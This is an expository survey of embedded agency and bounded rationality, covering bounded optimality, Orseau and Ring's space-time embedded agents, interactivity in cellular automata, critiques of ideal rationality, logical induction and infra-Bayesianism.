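Under bounded optimality, an agent's answer to Newcomb's problem matters only through its effect on the program's average score. Suppose a program could check for predictors before every decision, at a cost in time worth $1. With the usual payoffs, taking one box earns $979,000 more on average than taking both, so the check is worthwhile only if Newcomb's problem comes up more than once in 979,000 decisions. If it is rarer, a program that skips the check and always takes the larger available sum may be best, even for a designer convinced that one-boxing is right. A critic can still call the resulting choice irrational, as in Thorstad's cases of rational irrationality.

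Conversely, limits can make cooperation possible. Two unbounded players who know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times should defect throughout, because defection is best in the last round, therefore also in the one before, and so on. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with limited memory. If each machine has fewer states than a number that grows exponentially with the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate nearly all the time. In the simplest case, the players can't plan to defect in round 100 because they can't count that far.

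### When the environment runs the agent

Russell and Subramanian's agent has limited time, but its machine is still separate from the environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this separation in two steps. First, they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, while a separate and possibly unlimited machine runs the code. Then they remove the separate machine, so that the environment runs the code. The agent is now some of the environment's bits and has only the computation that the environment provides.

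The best agent of this kind is

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

The agent's part of the environment contains $\pi_t$ at step $t$, and the initial code $\pi_1$ may be at most $\tilde l$ bits long. The environment turns the earlier contents, $\pi_{<t}$, into $\pi_t$ with probability $\rho$. The utility $u$ depends on the contents so far, and step $t$ has weight $\gamma_t$.

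Unlike the formulas for AIXI and Self-AIXI, which maximize over actions, this one maximizes only over the agent's starting code. Orseau and Ring conclude that genuine choices are made only by whatever process wrote that code, such as a team of programmers, who are themselves part of the environment.

They illustrate the formula with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a special pattern, its "heart", and the utility is 1 for each step that the heart survives. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and may destroy the heart. Suppose a square that walls off its heart has a 0.1 probability of losing it at each step, and a square that dodges gliders has a 0.05 probability. The hearts then last 10 and 20 steps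 on average, so the second square is better. The calculation would be the same whether that square contained an elaborate model of gliders or was just a lucky arrangement of cells.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but object that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The objection seems right if we want help with design. The formula covers anvils, overheating and predictors who read source code, but in each case the solution is whichever initial code does best, and the formula doesn't show what the good codes have in common. It does make some questions precise, such as where the agent ends and the environment begins. In the Game of Life, for example, the heart may drift away from the cells where the agent started.

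### An automaton made of cells

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) assumes a little more. Its environments must be *universal*, meaning they can run any program, and *local*, meaning the same rule applies everywhere and each cell's next state depends only on nearby cells. The Game of Life is again the main example. The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite set of cells. Some receive inputs, some hold its internal state, and some produce outputs.

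This automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent that exchanges actions and observations with a partly observed environment, provided that, for some fixed number of steps, nothing outside the automaton affects its internal cells except through the input cells. Alexei's situation then accurately describes one region of a larger computation. The description fails if a glider can reach the internal cells by another route. So a dualistic model can be correct for an agent made of the same stuff as its world, while that condition holds.

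Demski and Garrabrant note that dualistic theories require the agent to be larger than its environment, but the boundary does not make the agent any larger. An automaton with 100 two-state internal cells can remember at most 100 bits, while the grid around it is infinite. Like Emmy, it is much smaller than its world, even though it may interact with that world as Alexei does with his.

What should such an agent do with its limited memory? *The World Is Bigger!* proposes a goal called *interactivity*. Let $K(x \mid y)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$, and let $K(x)$ be the length when it is given nothing. Interactivity is

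$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}).$$

Behaviour here includes both inputs and outputs. It scores highly if it is complex but predictable from the past. Three ways of producing the next 1,000 bits illustrate this.

| Behaviour | $K$(future) | $K$(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints 0 | small | small | about 0 |
| Prints coin tosses | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
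| Repeats 1,000 earlier coin tosses | about 1,000 | small | about 1,000 |

To repeat the tosses from memory, the agent has to store 1,000 bits, which a 100-cell automaton can't do. The first main theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the highest interactivity an agent can reach, and both depend on its capacity.

No program can compute interactivity in general, so *The World Is Bigger!* replaces it with a measure based on prediction errors. One predictor keeps learning while a copy of it stays frozen, and the agent's score is the amount by which learning reduces the error. The second theorem is that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity and, if it stops learning, does worse than it could. The part about learning nearly follows from the definition, because a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy and scores zero. It doesn't follow that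 an agent with some other goal must learn forever.

The experiments use neural networks whose only observations are their own past actions. Networks with ReLUs, a standard nonlinear unit, soon failed to sustain their interactivity. Linear networks sustained it by producing a slowly changing wave. Interactivity rose considerably with extra layers and slightly with wider ones. These results are evidence about which networks can keep learning, but they don't test the model of embeddedness, since the experiments have no outside world and nothing that could alter the agent.

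### Can an ideal guide an agent that is unable to follow it?

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to define the best decision before looking for practical methods. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, argues that taking embeddedness seriously makes the usual ideals irrelevant.

1. There is a class $S$ of strategies that agents can actually carry out.
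2. Observations provide evidence about which of these strategies work well.
3. The ideal rule $R$ is to find the best strategy in $S$, given the evidence, and follow it.
4. $R$ is not in $S$. In Solomonoff induction, for example, the strategies are computable but the rule that weighs them is not.
5. A real agent is a single member of $S$. Any searching or averaging that it can do is already part of that one strategy.
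6. So $R$ describes only the extra benefit of searching in a way that no real agent can.

Calling a good strategy an approximation to $R$ doesn't help, according to nostalgebraist. A strong chess player will often make the same moves as someone who consults every possible chess player and weights their advice by past results. But the strong player isn't doing this, even approximately.

One commenter compared the argument to saying that we need aeroplanes, not fluid dynamics. Engineers often start from an exact but impractical theory and add assumptions until a computer can handle it. When the system fails, those assumptions are the first things to check. Another commenter pointed out that perfect chess requires searching every line of play to the end of the game, but a program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays well.

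In reply, nostalgebraist noted that many different approximations lead to the same ideal, and the ideal doesn't explain why some of them are better than others. For example, after five terms, the series $4(1 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac15 - \ldots)$ for $\pi$ gives 3.34, while $2\sqrt3\,(1 - \tfrac{1}{3 \cdot 3} + \tfrac{1}{3^2 \cdot 5} - \ldots)$ gives 3.1426. Both converge to $\pi$, so the difference in accuracy must come from the series. Similarly, the success of a shallow search depends on facts about chess, such as how well one can judge an unfinished game. This is a good answer, but it doesn't refute the engineer's point, because she can't identify the assumptions she has added without knowing what she added them to.

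The most damaging reply cited reflective AIXI, which removes the gap in step 4. With a reflective oracle, the agent applying the rule belongs to the class of strategies the rule considers. The commenter who raised this added that embedded AIXIs converge on a Nash equilibrium against each other. That is a little loose, since Leike and colleagues proved their result for agents that explore by Thompson sampling. Still, nostalgebraist, who had not known of these results, accepted that they were relevant.

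A narrower claim about computation remains. A theory of rationality may have consequences for agents as powerful as the theory's ideal, or for agents of arbitrarily low power. Reflective AIXI is a theory of the first kind, so it can explain why reflective AIXI is well designed but not why a given robot is. Wyeth and Hutter consider the reliance on unlimited computation its main serious limitation, and say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

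The argument applies only partly to bounded optimality. An agent can't use bounded optimality to decide what to do, because it only runs its program, but a designer can use it to compare programs before installing one, as with the mail sorter. The designer then searches for a program, and the argument applies to her too if she tries to find the best way to search.

### Judging an agent by how it improves

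Abram Demski, in another exchange about embedded agency, doubts that we can judge a bounded agent by a single decision. An agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs can't be expected to decide correctly, by almost any definition. Even if it understands its situation, it may not yet have learned how to respond. We can only expect it to improve over time, as long as it survives.

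This view changes how we should treat edge cases. Demski wants to know how an agent came to face a problem, and he rejects the usual version of the smoking lesion because it doesn't explain this. He also doubts that anything organised like an agent could exist without a learning process somewhere in its past, since even a lookup table needs something to fill it in.

The other participant in the exchange replied that people recognised what cats want long before anyone knew about evolution. He argued that a cat learns a little and then dies, so a theory of agency should describe it as it is now. He thought understanding single decisions would be much easier and should come first. Demski conceded that a theory of long-run improvement tends to neglect finite problems. Suppose one agent makes a mistake at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and another makes one at every step with probability 0.01.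 The first agent is less likely to make a mistake at each step from 101 onwards. But over a life of 50 steps, it makes about 4.5 mistakes on average, while the agent that never improves makes 0.5.

### Uncertainty about one's own calculations

In a textbook chapter on bounded rationality, someone offers you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only have to say "181 and 457", which follows from arithmetic you already accept, so an agent whose beliefs obeyed the laws of probability would be certain of the answer and collect the money. A bounded agent has to act before finishing the calculation. Wyeth distinguishes two approaches to this kind of uncertainty, only one of which assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations.

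Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes the first approach. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If claims of some recognisable kind were always priced well below the fraction of them that turn out true, a trader could get rich by buying them all, so the prices have to adjust. About 22% of numbers near 82,717 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime, so $0.22 would be a reasonable price for "82,717 is prime" until someone finds a factor.

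Demski regards logical induction as the best example of his view. Its probabilities may contradict one another at any given time but become consistent in the limit, though this may take far too long to be practical. Wyeth similarly complains that current proposals for updateless decision theory that rely on such probabilities are supposed to beat every polynomial-time heuristic, but take exponential time themselves.

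Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, takes the second approach. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent guards against the worst case within that set. This lets a small agent describe part of a world that is too complex to describe in full. In the environment that copies actions back as rewards, for example, one hypothesis can fix every even bit as a copy of the bit before it and leave the odd bits completely open, whereas joint AIXI had no such hypothesis.

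Using a single probability can lead to a different choice from using a range. Suppose you can have either £15 for certain or £100 if 82,717 is prime. If you put the probability that it is prime at 0.22, the bet is worth £22, so you take it. If you are only willing to put the probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and you judge the bet by its worst case, it is worth £10, so you take the £15. The cautious choice turns out better here because 82,717 is 181 × 457, but caution can also go too far. If your range ran from 0 to 1, the bet would be worth nothing in the worst case, and you would choose a certain penny over it.

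Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism the more promising of the two because it aims at algorithms with provably good properties. But he cautions that a proof about one algorithm may not apply to a much more capable agent, which could have invented better algorithms.
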